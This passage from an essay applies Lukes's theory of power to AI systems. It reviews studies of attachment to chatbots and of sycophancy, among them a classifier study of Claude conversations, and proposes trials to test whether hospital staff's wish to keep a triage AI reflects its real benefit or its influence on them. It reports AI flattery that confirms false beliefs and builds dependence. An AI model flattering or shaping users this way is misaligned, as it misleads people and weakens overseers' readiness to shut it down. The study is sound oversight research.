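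The second study followed 234 university students in Singapore over time, so it is better evidence about whether use or attachment came first. Habitual use predicted growing attachment, and the attachment grew faster among students who thought of the AI as humanlike. Kim's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and something else, such as a lonely term, could have increased both use and attachment.

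Kim also proposes the concept of "reactivation resistance", people's ability to keep a system off once they have stopped it, while pressure builds to turn it back on. However, the results from the two studies concern closeness, which might have little effect on this ability. For example, many people who are fond of a car still sell it when the brakes fail.

Attachment to an AI also does not show that someone is worse off. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this attachment through five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Higher scores were associated with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive wellbeing.

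Experiments give a better idea of how much people benefit. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one from the University of British Columbia, in which first-semester students sent messages every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who wrote to another student chosen at random and by about 2 per cent among those who wrote to a chatbot, the same as among students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

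People may come to want more of something that makes their situation worse. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports a 12-month study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, and this use seemed to make them lonelier later. The researchers observed people's chatbot use rather than assigning it, so the study can't establish causation.

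The benefits of a chatbot can also be hard to separate from attachment to it. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, chatbots that responded with more emotional intelligence improved people's personal wellbeing but reduced their social wellbeing, and feeling close to the chatbot drove both effects. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports similarly mixed results from two studies of ChatGPT, where use was associated with less loneliness but more dependence. One was a randomised trial, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so it could not distinguish the chatbot's effect from that of, say, a change of season.

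In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found that the AI created more closeness than human partners only when the researchers labelled it as human. Hospital staff know that their triage system is software, which is some reason to expect them to feel less attached to it.

### Flattery and persuasion

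*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI influence on users in ordinary use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

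| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in software development | below 1% |

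Most often, the AI agreed too readily with something false that the user already suspected, and the user came back for more agreement. The AI rarely invented the false belief itself. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes this as a property of systems that developers have optimised for users' approval, with no intention to manipulate anyone. That would count as influence in Lukes's sense if the developer could have found out about it.

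Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and some of these users wrote that they regretted a message the AI had drafted. But ratings were above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. This is the difficulty Lukes described, since people can't complain about being misled if they don't know it has happened.

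High ratings don't show that the AI made users want agreement, because many arrived looking for it. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they could not track how anyone's wishes changed over months. They also could not tell how users would have rated a more candid answer. They tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, which counts against the idea that training strongly rewards them.

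Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that flattery changes people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in all. People who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A director flattered by an AI system might likewise become surer of an early decision to buy it.

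AI can also change minds by giving good reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Lukes was undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes the change but the other person accepts the reasons freely. If the AI's evidence persuaded the director that the ranking was sound, it would be odd to call the result domination.

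None of these studies measured whether people with the authority to shut down a system became less willing to do so. The closest measure was users' willingness to use a chatbot again, but closing a chat window doesn't cause an outage. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested to keep it, but they were not the people who could decide whether to shut it down.

### Who decides that a want is not one's own

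A critic might tell the medical director that the director's satisfaction with the system was manufactured by six years of using it. The director has used the system every day, has seen the figures and can explain why the ranking makes sense, while the critic may never have worked in a hospital. Yet the critic can treat the director's agreement as confirmation of the theory and any disagreement as a sign of how deep the influence goes. Nelson Polsby made this complaint about theories of class, arguing that an analyst who is allowed to assign people "real" interests can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree.

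A further objection is that every want comes from somewhere. The director's original dislike of the ranking may have come from a professor in medical school, and no obvious rule makes the wants of the first year more authentic than those of the sixth. Another early critic, Ted Benton, asked how anyone could know that A had lost enough power for B's choice to count as free, or that no third party was now influencing B. Benton also doubted that a person with a radically different upbringing would still be the same person. The theory is also dangerous in practice, because it gives officials who believe they know what people really want an excuse to ignore what people say.

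Lukes concedes that the phrase "false consciousness" has an ugly history and that no single list of real interests will settle every dispute. But Lukes still uses it to name the power to mislead, which plainly exists, as censorship and disinformation show. Recognising this power does not entitle anyone to overrule the people it affects. Lukes also says that it only ever affects part of a person's experience. People can see through an arrangement and still go along with it because they would suffer by resisting.

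The objection defeats any argument that infers manipulation from satisfaction alone. It is weaker when someone can identify a particular means of influence, such as a report to the director that left out waiting times by age, and show that people who receive the full figures reach a different view. The director can then look at the full figures and decide, which is much less patronising than having an expert decide for them.

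People may also stay silent without having changed what they want. The political scientist James Scott argued that people under domination mostly pretend to accept it and resist in private. Lukes thinks Scott was right about many cases but wrong to extend the claim to nearly all of them. Nurses who praise the triage system in meetings but quietly move patients up the list at night have kept their own views, which an anonymous survey might reveal.

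### Testing for shaped wants

The most direct test is to ask people what they want before and after a period without the system. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook, paying randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, these people used Facebook less and valued it less than people who had stayed on. Part of the value they had placed on it seems to have depended on using it every day.

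A hospital could test whether a break from an AI system changes how many staff want to keep it by removing the system from half its wards, chosen at random, for a month. Suppose 80 per cent of staff want to keep the system before the break. Support then falls to 60 per cent in the wards without it and to 75 per cent in the others, perhaps because of a bad story in the news. The break accounts for a drop of 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) uses this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, to estimate how social and emotional use changes people's view of AI, including their dependence on it.

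The 15 points would still need interpreting. Staff who practise sorting patients for a month get better at it, and may want the system less because they need it less. To check this, the hospital would have to measure how well they worked at the start and end of the break. If their work had not improved but they wanted the system back less, attachment or habit would be the better explanation.

To detect adaptation, researchers could give good fallbacks to some people at random and compare them with people who lack them. A health ministry, for example, could pay for trained clerks in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals. The choice should be random because hospitals that kept their clerks on their own may have distrusted the system from the beginning. If directors at the chosen hospitals began to complain about the ranking of elderly patients, although it was the same everywhere, their earlier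 contentment had probably depended on having no alternative. Lukes cites a similar case from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which women in Andhra Pradesh joined development groups and quickly stopped seeing merit in traditions of deference that they had once thought good.

A blind comparison could test whether staff are attached to a familiar system. Staff could judge two rankings of the same patients without knowing which one came from that system. If they prefer its ranking only when they can see its name, their preference isn't based on the ranking's quality.

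To protect people from an AI's influence, Komissarov suggests a kind of inoculation that first exposes them to a weakened form of it. Nurses might practise with an AI that agrees with their mistakes, and then find out what it did. Short videos containing weakened examples of manipulation have made viewers better at identifying manipulative content, but Komissarov says nobody has properly tested this approach on AI. If nurses who had the training became much less keen on the system than those who hadn't, some of the earlier enthusiasm had rested on misplaced trust.

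| Main reason for wanting the system | After a month without it | With a good fallback | In a blind comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | People still want it back | They want it less, in line with the smaller benefit | They prefer its work |
| Attachment | They miss it, then probably less | They still want it | They have no preference |
| Adaptation | Old complaints may return | Complaints appear | They may prefer a corrected version |
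| Influence | The want fades if it needed constant renewal | It changes little while the influence continues | The result depends on whether it changed their standards |

These are predictions, and real people will often fit more than one row. The board can make its own test easier by writing down, before it buys a system, what would make it stop using that system. Suppose it decides to stop if elderly patients wait over an hour longer than others. When the gap reaches 90 minutes in the sixth year, the members may want to raise the limit to two hours. If they can point to something they have since learned, such as better evidence about which patients are at risk, their wants have changed for a good reason. If they can only say that everyone is used to the gap, they have grounds to distrust the new limit.

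None of this yet measures whether people would keep a system off. A hospital that already runs yearly drills without AI could find out by asking each ward, at the end of its drill day, whether to keep the AI off for one more day. The ward would have a real choice and would bear most of the loss from the extra day. Over several years, the hospital could see whether fewer wards said yes, and whether their fallbacks had worsened enough to explain any decline.
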